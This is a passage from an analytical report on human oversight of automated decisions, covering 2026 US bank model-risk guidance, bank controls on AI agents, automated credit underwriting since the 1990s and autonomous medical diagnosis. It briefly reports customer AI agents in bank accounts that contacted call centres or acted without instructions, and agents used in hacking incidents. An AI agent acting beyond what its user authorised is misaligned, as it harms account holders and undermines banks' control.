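Validators also need enough influence to get problems fixed. In its 2011 cover letter, the Federal Reserve used the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and bring about changes. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that the old guidance suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. This makes sense under the cost model, in which employees have little reason to look for errors if they would lose little by missing one.

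Finally, the bank monitors both systems while they are in use. The credit model may become less accurate in a recession, and the letter tool's output may change when its supplier updates the language model. Under the old guidance, banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year.

None of these steps requires anyone to approve individual decisions. Under SR 11-7 alone, a validated credit model could refuse applicants by itself, and the bank could have let the letter tool send letters by itself. Model risk management is therefore closer to the audits that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer than to prior approval. Withdrawing the guidance wouldn't directly remove a person from any loan or payment decision, but it might make it easier for banks to use agents in those decisions.

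The letter tool may not have counted as a model, because the definition in the 2011 guidance covered only methods with quantitative output. Some banks seem to have applied the guidance to language models anyway. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that holding language models rigidly to rules made for statistical models was slowing even thoughtful uses.

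### The change in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the old guidance. The OCC published the new version as Bulletin 2026-13 and the Fed published it as SR 26-2. Sullivan & Cromwell's comparison shows how much looser it is:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Only complex ones, excluding simple arithmetic and most fixed rules |
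| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
| Which banks | No minimum size from the OCC or the Fed | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | No set frequency |
| Board of directors | Approves policies and reviews them annually | No specific duties |
| Unimportant models | A simpler approach may be enough | Listing and monitoring them may be enough |
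| Models from suppliers | Independent validation and contingency plans | Understanding and monitoring them, with no explicit call for contingency plans |

The agencies also made clear that banks may depart from the new guidance. The OCC wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

The guidance still covers the hypothetical credit model, but the bank can decide how often to validate it. It doesn't cover the letter tool or any agent that a bank lets send wire transfers. In April, the agencies therefore had more specific advice for a model that predicts defaults than for an agent that could empty an account. They said they left out generative AI and agents because both are new and changing quickly.

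The agencies still expect banks to apply their general risk management to agents, even though the new guidance doesn't cover them. Sullivan & Cromwell also point to a footnote in the guidance, in which regulators warn that they may act against violations of law, or "unsafe or unsound practices", that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner can no longer criticise a bank just for skipping an annual validation, but can step in if weak controls make the bank unsafe. This gives banks less reason to pay for validation reports that nobody reads. But regulators may step in only after a bank has been running a badly controlled system for some time.

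The old guidance wasn't formally binding either, but banks had good reason to treat it as if it were. According to the American Banker article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule. The article supports dropping guidance that didn't suit language models, but raises the concern that regulators put nothing in its place.

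They did promise to ask banks and others for information about the use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future". Such requests often come before new rules. The request was still planned in July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

### What examiners ask

The OCC and the Fed have begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening, according to a Reuters story in The Daily Record, *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). Examiners asked about human oversight, who has authority to intervene, and whether the bank has a "kill switch" to shut a system down. They also asked how banks check their suppliers and what the banks would do if a supplier's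 system failed. One source said that AI came up in every bank examination.

The kill-switch question seems well chosen, since a third of the bankers in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* named kill switches as the AI risk area where their bank was least prepared.

By October, three US regulators were asking about more than banks' ordinary products. They wanted to know whether banks used Chinese AI or deployed agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

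The OCC then published a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is a recent executive order's term for what the government used to call AI. The framework covers generative AI and agents in jobs such as lending, payments and customer service.

In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that banks could give agents less autonomy and more direct human oversight in uses where mistakes would do more damage. This main principle closely resembles the claim that buyers keep tighter control over higher-stakes uses. For example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than a much more sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

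The framework distinguishes prior approval from monitoring, much as the ladder of control does. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the choice between them may depend on the possible harm, the agent's autonomy, whether its actions are reversible, and how many actions it takes. The last factor could conflict with the others. If a payment agent makes 50,000 irreversible transfers a day, their irreversibility is a reason to require prior approval, but nobody could carefully approve that many.

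But the framework sets no expectations for banks. The OCC writes that controls "could" increase and that high-stakes uses "may" warrant more oversight, so a bank that relaxes its controls wouldn't be breaking a rule. Still, Morrison Foerster thinks the framework shows what examiners may consider, so banks will probably prepare for their questions.

The OCC lets banks take human oversight into account when they classify an agent's risk, which could confuse future research comparing risk ratings with oversight. Suppose a bank would have rated a payment agent high-risk but rates it medium-risk because an employee approves every transfer. A researcher would find strict control over a "medium-risk" agent, and the high-risk group would lose one of its best-supervised agents. Banks would then look less careful at high stakes than they are.

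### What banks let their own agents do

JPMorgan provides the most specific public description. Adolfo Lopez, a senior vice president of corporate technology at the bank, told a conference panel that most work with agents is "assistant or delegative" and not completely autonomous (*JPMorgan executive says only regulation is keeping AI in check*, Mahoning Matters, May 2026). SAS, the software company that organized the conference, says typical jobs for agents include identity checks and opening customer accounts. The agent collects the information and spots missing documents, while employees remain accountable for important outcomes.

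An agent is on the lowest rung of the ladder if it gathers documents and an employee then decides. "Delegative" is vaguer, because an agent given a whole task may finish it without asking anyone. Another panellist, Andrea Pohlman of the insurer Allianz, preferred "human in the lead" to "human in the loop". That phrase is also vague, because someone can be in the lead on 10,000 insurance claims without reading any of them.

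Banks are also using agents more widely. Mahoning Matters reports that JPMorgan had agents in the workflows of 80 services, that Citi's Arc platform lets employees create agents, and that Wells Fargo had been working with Google since 2025 to bring agents into its workplace. These figures and announcements may overstate how advanced adoption is. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise being skeptical of banks' claims about AI, partly because there is no clear definition of adoption.

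Under SR 11-7, the people who checked a model were separate from those who built it. When a Citi employee builds an agent for their own work, the same person may design it, test it and approve what it does. Approval rates don't show whether anyone else checked the agent. The lack of a separate check may be fine for an agent that summarises meetings, but it would be risky for one that can change customers' records.

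In its May 2026 risk report, the OCC found that the banks it supervises were taking a "measured approach" to generative AI and agents. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), banks mostly used them to raise productivity and improve customer service, and kept people involved in the work. The OCC added that banks "may consider expanding" their use to "material financial decisions". It is unclear whether the OCC was predicting this or permitting it, but it evidently didn't expect agents to stay in minor jobs.

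Lopez compared an agent to a new employee and said that a person must stay in the loop until the agent earns the bank's trust. This fits the claim that banks keep tighter control over uses where more is at stake, but not the claim that they maintain that control over time. If the trust rests on a clean record, that record is poor evidence that the agent won't make rare errors.

Lopez also said "it's the regulations that constrain us". Taken literally, this counts against the argument from self-interest, because it implies that JPMorgan would give agents more freedom if the law allowed. But Lopez also mentioned the bank's reputation and said agents had yet to earn trust, so the article's headline overstates the point. Executives who want lighter regulation also have a reason to blame it for their own caution.

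### When customers bring their own agents

The most visible restrictions on agents in 2026 applied to bank customers' own agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 22 October that major US banks had detected outside agents operating in customers' accounts. Usually a customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Bank executives worried about what such an agent might do if the customer had also let it make purchases or move money. Some agents contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions from the customer.

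Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents from its platforms, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) also names Wells Fargo. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not seen any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", so at least that bank seems to have acted before it had a confirmed case.

Most banks already allowed read-only access or were moving towards it. With this access, an agent can look at a customer's balance and suggest paying a bill, but can't pay it. That puts the agent on the lowest rung of the ladder, alongside existing budgeting apps such as Quicken.

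The buyers in this episode were the banks' customers, and some of them gave agents far more access than their banks thought safe. The episode is therefore poor evidence that buyers are careful when money is at stake. The control came from the banks, as third parties, which could face complaints, refund claims and damage to their reputations if an agent emptied an account. The banks may also have had a commercial motive, since customers who manage their money through somebody else's agent have less reason to open the bank's app.

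The restrictions on outside agents don't show how a bank treats its own, because a bank could sensibly block every outside agent while giving its own agents more and more freedom. JPMorgan can decide what its own agent can access, test it beforehand and record who authorised each action. But when a customer's agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank may be unable to tell whether it is dealing with the customer, an agent following orders, an agent acting on its own or a thief.

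The restrictions may also be temporary. Bank executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents and that the industry needs a middle ground. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, a group that sets standards for logging in, thinks restricting agents is right for now. He hopes that digital credentials will let a customer sign a permission the bank can check, limiting what an agent may do. For example, a customer might let an agent pay utility bills of up to $300. The customer would approve the limits once instead of approving each payment.

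Such limits work only if someone keeps them up to date. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for auditors and security specialists, told Daly that companies should reassess their controls whenever they update a model, connect a new tool, change a prompt or widen an agent's mandate. He also wants auditors to test whole sequences of actions, since steps that each pass their own check can still do harm in combination. For example, an agent allowed to update a supplier's bank details and then pay that supplier could send money to a fraudster.

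### Why the April change is a poor test

In April, the agencies withdrew their most detailed guidance on models and left agents out of the new version. One could compare what banks did before and after the change, but nobody seems to have published that comparison, and it would be hard to interpret.

The old guidance was about checking models, so its withdrawal should mainly affect how many agents banks deploy and how well they test them. If banks responded by deploying more agents and having employees approve every agent action, the number of human approvals would rise even though the banks had become less cautious.

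Banks also had other reasons to be careful. The laws on lending and money laundering still applied when Lopez's complaint about regulation appeared, two weeks after the agencies withdrew SR 11-7. A bank that refuses loans unlawfully or breaks sanctions faces the same penalties as before. The agencies had also announced that they were considering more measures on AI, and a bank that expects new rules may keep its old controls rather than dismantle them and rebuild them a year later.

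General supervision was also changing, in different directions. Examiners asked more about AI, but the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee complained that recent policies had made it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Regulators were also rewriting their guidance on suppliers, and the Federal Reserve (2026) announced in November that the public would have longer to comment, in *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*. Many banks buy their AI, so that guidance could matter more for agents than SR 11-7 did.

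Banks that read about security incidents involving AI agents had a new reason to control their own, whatever the guidance said. OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The security company CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese agent and Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. Anand and colleagues quote a senior executive at a large European bank who feared major damage to banks and markets within six months.

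These influences could easily mask each other's effects. Suppose the April change alone would have led banks to drop human approval for a tenth of their agents' tasks, and the incidents alone would have led them to add it to another tenth. The share of tasks with approval would stay the same, and an optimist could wrongly conclude that banks' caution had never depended on regulators. Agents also improved during 2026, which gave banks another reason to loosen control, apart from the guidance.

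The $30 billion threshold might allow a better test for credit models. Banks with $29 billion and $31 billion in assets are presumably very similar, but the new guidance is aimed mainly at the larger one. If the smaller banks start validating their models much less often, regulatory guidance was probably responsible for some of their earlier validation. The comparison is flawed, though, because the OCC also seems to use $30 billion as the limit for supervising a bank as a community bank, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The comparison also can't be used for agents, because the guidance excludes them at banks of every size.

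Researchers would need to follow the tasks that banks had already given to agents by March 2026. They could also compare these banks with similar ones in a country that did not change its guidance. This would not completely isolate the banks' own choice, but it would show whether control over the same tasks had loosened.

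## Automated credit decisions since the 1990s

Banks may be cautious with agents only because agents are new. Lending shows what happened with an older technology. In the early 1990s, an employee judged almost every US mortgage application by hand. By 2001, lenders were using automated systems for just over 60% of loans, even though a mortgage is the largest debt most people ever take on. US federal law didn't require a person to make the decision, so lenders could largely choose whether to keep human control.

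### From credit scores to automated mortgages

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay. To build one, statisticians study thousands of past borrowers and work out which facts in their credit files predicted falling behind, such as missed payments or credit cards close to their limit. Each fact then adds or subtracts points. FICO scores, the best known in the US, usually run from 300 to 850. The lender decides how to use the score, for example by refusing everyone below 620.

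Automated underwriting combines a credit score with other facts about the loan and the borrower, such as the down payment, savings, and debt payments as a share of income. The two main systems came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, released in 1995, used statistics on how past loans had performed, while Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter mostly automated the company's existing manual rules until about 1997 (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025, *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*).

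Under those manual rules, one serious weakness was often enough to get an application rejected, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). For instance, debt payments could usually take up no more than 36% of income. Loan Prospector could weigh a weakness against the applicant's strengths, and it accepted some borrowers whose debt payments took up 72% of income.

For most loans, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution". For government-backed loans, it used "refer" instead of "caution". Desktop Underwriter also uses "refer", alongside "approve". An "accept" meant that the loan met Freddie Mac's credit standards. An underwriter could still examine and approve a loan marked "caution" or "refer". Lenders therefore had people review the applications that looked risky and let software clear the rest. In terms of the cost model, they reviewed loans where p, the chance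 of an error, was high, rather than loans where a large sum was at stake.

Lenders adopted these systems slowly at first. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995, and some lenders complained that it saved them nothing. In the first half of 1997, lenders ran less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system. Use jumped in 1998, when falling interest rates led huge numbers of homeowners to refinance. Without the software, lenders would have had to hire many more underwriters. This shortage of staff seems to have mattered at least as much as any new evidence that the software was accurate.

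The systems also left fewer applications to people over time. Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, ran the applications that Loan Prospector received in 2002 through three versions of the software. The 1995 version accepted 51.8% of the applications from low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83.4%. The share that would have needed an underwriter to get a loan fell from about 48% to 17%. Because the applications were the same, a change in the mix of borrowers can't explain the drop. This is some of the clearest evidence against the claim that human control persists when the stakes stay the same.

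People remained involved in the process. Software cut the time for a credit decision from days or weeks to minutes, but Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that the time from application to closing fell by only about four days among early users of Loan Prospector. Presumably somebody still had to check documents and value the house.

### Which loans people still judge

Software makes most decisions on credit cards, often within seconds. Lenders publish few figures on this, but better ones exist for online personal loans. Upstart, a US company whose AI assesses borrowers for banks and investors, says in its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) that 91% of its loans in the first half of 2026 involved no human work by Upstart, up from 69% in its *2021 Annual Report*.

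That percentage is a share of loans rather than applications, which makes the process look more automated than it is. According to Upstart's *2024 Annual Report*, automated applications turned into loans about three times as often as those that needed manual steps. If so, 91% of loans corresponds to roughly 77% of applications. For car loans and home-equity credit, Upstart also leaves out any manual steps after it approves the loan, partly because the law in some places requires a person to act before the money goes out.

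Khoei, who studies automated lending, finds that some car lenders rely heavily on software while others still leave most decisions to people, and calls this a puzzle given how well automation seems to perform. Lenders may keep people involved in case the economy changes in a way unlike anything in the model's data.

At one small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, people made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020 and AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023, according to slides for *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. The company then put loan officers back in charge and limited the AI to making recommendations. This is a rare example of a buyer restoring prior human approval after trying full autonomy. It supports the optimists' view, though it is only one company.

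Loan size poorly explains the order in which lenders automated. Mortgage lenders were using automated underwriting in 1995, but one of the ten largest US car lenders had people decide on applications until 2013, even though car loans are much smaller. The Zhejiang lender's loans, typically several hundred thousand yuan, are also smaller than most US mortgages. Mortgages do get more human attention than Upstart's loans, which are far smaller and averaged about $7,600 in the second quarter of 2026.

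Standardisation and good data seem to explain more than loan size does. Mortgage lenders had similar contracts, credit files on nearly every applicant, a house as security, and repayment records from huge numbers of earlier loans. A small firm may have no public accounts, and its prospects may depend on one customer that only the loan officer knows about. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to compare, say, $100,000 and $700,000 mortgages for borrowers with equally good records.

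### Machines against underwriters

In an early comparison, human underwriters were worse than Loan Prospector, an automated system, at predicting which borrowers would fall behind on their mortgages. Gates and colleagues had Loan Prospector assess nearly 1,000 mortgages that people had assessed in 1993 and 1994, then checked which borrowers later fell 90 days behind.

| Loan Prospector (1995 version) | Underwriter | Share of loans | Serious delinquency (average = 1) |
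|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

When underwriters and the software disagreed, the software was right far more often. Overall, the loans that underwriters accepted did slightly worse (1.03 times the average) than those they marked "caution" (0.96 times), so their verdicts had essentially no predictive value here. Underwriters did no better on the loans that Loan Prospector would have sent them for a second look.

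Gates and colleagues worked for Freddie Mac, which owned the software. The loans also came from an affordable-housing programme that approved them despite the cautions. The data excluded applications that underwriters had rejected outright, which may be the ones they judged most accurately.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that avoids most of these problems. The large car lender that kept human underwriters until 2013 then randomly assigned about 2 million applications, half to people and half to software that replaced them entirely, and made about 140,000 loans. Profit was 26.4% of the money invested on the loans that people made and 2.7 percentage points higher on the software's loans, which were also 1.6 points less likely to default. People did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex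 ones. If that holds elsewhere, lenders that send their riskiest applications to people are giving them the ones on which they do worst compared with software.

Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender imposed extra conditions on high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters, who earned commission, approved a suspicious number of risky loans just below that limit. Jansen and colleagues report that, among loans just below the limit, those approved by the software were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than those approved by underwriters. The cost model predicts this kind of incentive problem.

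The lender gained more than its customers did, since the software charged interest rates about 0.44 points higher and some of the extra profit therefore came from borrowers. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams noted in *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the study, that managers sent the software more of the applications as they grew more confident in it. Both camps expect buyers to do this after a good record, and the software's record was unusually strong.

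But the experiment compared people with software, so it can't show whether people add anything when they review the software's proposals. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) come closer to testing that in *Machine plus man*. They worked with a company whose AI recommends how much credit suppliers should give their business customers. A random half of the suppliers (428 in total, according to an earlier version of the study) got a slider that let them adjust the recommendation. Their portfolios later became less risky than those of the other suppliers, and their sales orders grew more.

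The slider helped most with customers that had no social media accounts, for which the AI presumably had the least data. In the earlier version, credit risk improved only for private firms with neither public accounts nor social media. So people were useful when they had information the model lacked. Costello and colleagues caution that the experiment was short and covered only one kind of credit. Suppliers without sliders could also depart from the recommendation, so the study compares more discretion with less.

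Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about the Zhejiang lender. Its loan officers added more profit when a decision depended on information that is hard to put into a database, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

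### Racial disparities

Concern about racial bias was one reason for automating mortgage decisions. In the 1990s, a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston drew attention to discrimination against minority applicants, and some policymakers wanted more objective decisions. Others feared that software would repeat the inequalities in its data. Longhofer warns in *Mortgage Scoring and the Myth of Overrides* that human review can also bring bias back when lenders overrule a score on subjective grounds.

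The evidence mostly favours the software over people, though it doesn't show that software is fair. Gates and colleagues report earlier work in which Loan Prospector predicted defaults better than underwriters did for both minority and other borrowers, and each new version accepted more minority applicants. Jansen and colleagues cite several studies that found less discrimination by algorithmic lenders.

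Bias in a lending algorithm is hard to measure because default rates can differ between groups even when the lender applies the same rule to both. Suppose a lender predicts risk perfectly and approves everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the second group will default much more often. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) explains this problem and compares profits instead. At the online lender it audited, loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%.

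By this test, the lender was somewhat too generous to Black borrowers and too strict with women. But the test measures lending decisions from the lender's point of view, so it can't show whether Black applicants had weaker credit files because of earlier discrimination. Still, nobody could find gaps this small by reading applications one at a time, as the recommendations in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also suggest.

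### What lenders use instead of approval

Lenders replaced most individual approvals with checks on large numbers of loans and with rules on who pays for certain mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of control.

One check is back-testing, which compares a model's predictions with actual results. US regulators' old guidance on models encouraged it. Gates and colleagues sorted mortgages from lower-income neighbourhoods into ten groups by Loan Prospector's estimate of their risk. In the group rated riskiest, 16.1% of loans became seriously delinquent, compared with about 0.1% in the group rated safest.

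Because loan results come in late, a lender may make a year's worth of bad loans before it discovers that its model was too optimistic. In 2026, Upstart still expected the personal loans it arranged between April 2023 and March 2024 to miss their target returns.

Under repurchase duties, the company that arranged a loan must buy it back if the loan broke the rules. Upstart may have to do so if, for example, the borrower used a stolen identity or the loan violated lending law. Its repurchase and indemnity payments came to $35.6 million in the first half of 2026, when investors and lending partners held about $17 billion of loans it might in theory have to cover. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac impose similar duties on mortgage lenders. These duties discourage careless paperwork, but the new owner usually bears the loss when a loan followed every rule and defaulted because the model misjudged the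 borrower.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations also require lenders to explain refusals. A lender generally has 30 days to tell the applicant the specific main reasons, or how to obtain them. It can't just say that the score was too low, but "too many recent late payments" would be specific enough. Upstart's *No Action Letter Application* (2020), a filing with the consumer finance regulator, lists these notices among the company's standard documents. A notice helps an applicant find a payment that the credit bureau recorded wrongly, but it doesn't help much if the facts are right and the model gives them too much weight.

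Examiners check lenders for discrimination, often by comparing how they treat similar applicants from different groups. They have also traditionally looked for disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group disproportionately without a good business reason. In 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for it, so the checks that replaced human approval can weaken too.

None of these four controls has a person check the software's output before it becomes a decision. EU law goes further. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score that largely determines a refusal can itself count as an automated decision.

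### What 2008 does and doesn't show

There is weak evidence that lenders should have kept people in charge of credit decisions, even though millions of US mortgages went bad in the years around 2008 and the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008.

Automated underwriting loosened credit. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users of Loan Prospector, which applied new statistical rules, with early users of Desktop Underwriter, which at first applied the old manual rules. Both groups automated at the same time, so the comparison isolates the effect of the new rules. The share of loans above 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 22%, and house prices rose faster where Loan Prospector's early users had a larger market share. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan think the technology may have contributed to the early stages of the housing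 boom. They cite an earlier study by Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, which concluded that the technology had no material effect on house prices.

Even if it did contribute, loosening the rules is different from removing the person, because underwriters could have applied the same looser rules by hand, only more slowly. Subprime lenders, which served the riskiest borrowers, at first showed little interest in the two systems. And human discretion didn't reliably prevent bad lending. Jansen and colleagues cite research by Keys and others showing that the number of loans jumped just above a credit score of 620, where lenders could sell them more easily, even though those loans defaulted more often. Lenders that sell their loans have less reason to care whether borrowers repay, whether a person or a system makes the decision.

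The crisis is better evidence of the danger of shared errors. Gates and colleagues tested Loan Prospector on payments through 2002, after years of rising house prices. Borrowers in trouble could often sell or refinance, so even perfectly accurate predictions would have revealed little about how the system would perform if prices fell nationwide. When many lenders use the same two systems, they also change their standards together. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that house prices moved more closely together in places that shared a system. A person approving each loan probably wouldn't have noticed either problem.

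Lenders that wanted to return to manual underwriting might also have struggled to find people who could do it. A mortgage executive told National Mortgage News that after the crisis there were "not a lot of good, solid manual underwriters left", and that many younger ones had only worked with automated systems. This fits the warning by Kulveit and colleagues that firms stop training people for work they expect to automate.

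### How far the precedent reaches

Lending is strong evidence that buyers won't always insist on human approval of high-stakes decisions. US lenders gave up much of that approval within about seven years, in a regulated industry, for the largest loans most households ever take. They kept it longest where the software lacked information, which isn't necessarily where the most money was at stake.

But lenders had good reasons to automate that buyers of AI agents may not have. A credit model only estimates risk, and it can't move money to another account or delete a database. The most a lender can lose on a loan is roughly the amount it lent, and within a few years it learns whether the borrower repaid. With 140,000 loans, Jansen and colleagues could measure a difference of 1.6 percentage points in defaults. In *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin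 (2009) found that credit scoring seems to have raised one car-finance company's profits by about $1,000 a loan.

An agent that only pays invoices resembles a credit model because it takes thousands of similar actions and the company using it can count the wrong payments. Companies may well stop requiring human approval for such an agent, as lenders did for credit models. But an agent that runs a company's computer systems may face a situation only once, and one mistake could cost more than all its earlier work was worth. A buyer who followed the lenders' example and stopped approving that agent's actions would lack the evidence that justified the lenders' decision.

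## Medicine: diagnosis without a clinician, and insurers' refusals

Lenders could stop approving each loan individually partly because a bad loan costs only money and the lender finds out within a few years. A missed disease can blind or kill a patient. Even so, US and European regulators have let a few AI systems report results that no clinician reads, after trials that counted the systems' errors. Some US health insurers, by contrast, kept a doctor's signature on refusals to pay, but at one insurer the doctors reportedly spent little more than a second on each.

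### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the eye exams they should. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for this damage in photographs. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the agency had authorised in any field of medicine, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

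The test takes place in an ordinary primary care clinic:

1. A member of staff with about four hours of training takes four photographs of the patient's retinas.
2. The software checks the photographs within seconds. It may ask for new ones or, for about a quarter of patients, for drops to widen the pupils.
3. It reports whether it has detected more than mild disease.
4. The clinic refers patients with a positive result to an eye specialist. The others should have another test in a year.

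A specialist therefore examines everyone who tests positive before any treatment. Only a negative result takes effect without a clinician, but a false negative is more dangerous than a false positive, because the patient may not have another eye exam for a year.

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten clinics. For the 819 whose results could be fully analysed, Abràmoff and colleagues compared the system's output with the verdict of expert graders, who had better photographs to work from:

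| Expert graders' verdict | System detected disease | System gave the all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198 people) | 173 | 25 |
| No or mild disease (621 people) | 65 | 556 |

About 4% of the people the system cleared had the disease. After statistical adjustment, the system detected 87.2% of diseased patients and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both figures exceeded the targets set before the trial (85% and 82.5%). The system also flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

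A doctor's review might not have caught many of the 25 missed cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of such disease. But those doctors examined different patients, and Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR. The trial also had no expert verdict for 40 people, and if the system was wrong about all of them, it detected only 80.7% of diseased patients.

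The FDA limited the system to adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The system also checks for only one group of problems. It gave the all-clear to six people with a sign that can indicate glaucoma and to 13 with signs that can accompany macular degeneration. An eye specialist might have noticed these signs, so a clinic that removes the clinician from the test also loses the chance to find problems it wasn't testing for.

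The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract for the system's errors, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. In the cost model, this moves much of the loss from the clinic to the maker, so the clinic has less reason to pay a specialist to check the photographs. The maker also has more reason to get the software right, as long as it has enough money or insurance to pay for its mistakes.

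### Few autonomous products and modest demand

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none of them uses generative AI. *Novel Approaches for Early Detection of Retinal Diseases Using Artificial Intelligence* names three cleared devices that screen for diabetic eye disease: IDx-DR, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. These three work without a clinician and make up about 0.2% of the list. A few other entries may also work without one, but radiology products typically mark suspicious areas, take measurements or move urgent scans up a radiologist's queue.

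So clinicians remain in charge of the results from nearly all medical AI. This fits the optimists' expectation, but buyers may not be the cause. A company that wants to sell an autonomous device has to persuade the FDA that the device is safe without a doctor, and it may choose the easier application, for a device that a clinician oversees.

Europe has gone further with chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European clearance for ChestLink, which reports an X-ray without a radiologist if it is highly confident that the image is normal. Radiologists read the rest. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on images from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3%. But it cleared only 28% of the normal ones, or about 8% of all the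 X-rays, so a hospital that used it would still need people to read more than nine in ten.

Clearance doesn't show that anyone wants an autonomous product. IDx-DR's maker reports that over 1,000 clinics have it, but insurance claims suggest it is used much less than that implies. Stanford researchers counted about 15,000 US claims for autonomous eye screening up to June 2023, in a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes. Their database doesn't include every claim, but *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* also describes uptake as modest, citing an analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023.

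Clinics had unusually good reasons to buy the test, including the trial and the maker's acceptance of liability. The test also had its own billing code from 2021. According to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, the American Diabetes Association's 2020 standards of care supported it, and it counted towards a quality measure for health plans.

The slow uptake could reflect caution about leaving diagnosis to a machine. It could equally reflect cost, since a clinic needs a retinal camera, trained staff and enough diabetic patients to pay for both. Some clinics send the same kind of photographs to a human specialist elsewhere. If that service spread just as slowly, the machine's autonomy probably wasn't what deterred buyers.

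### One reader fewer for mammograms

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 106,000 women got either this standard reading or one supported by AI. The AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one read the rest. This cut the number of human readings by 44%.

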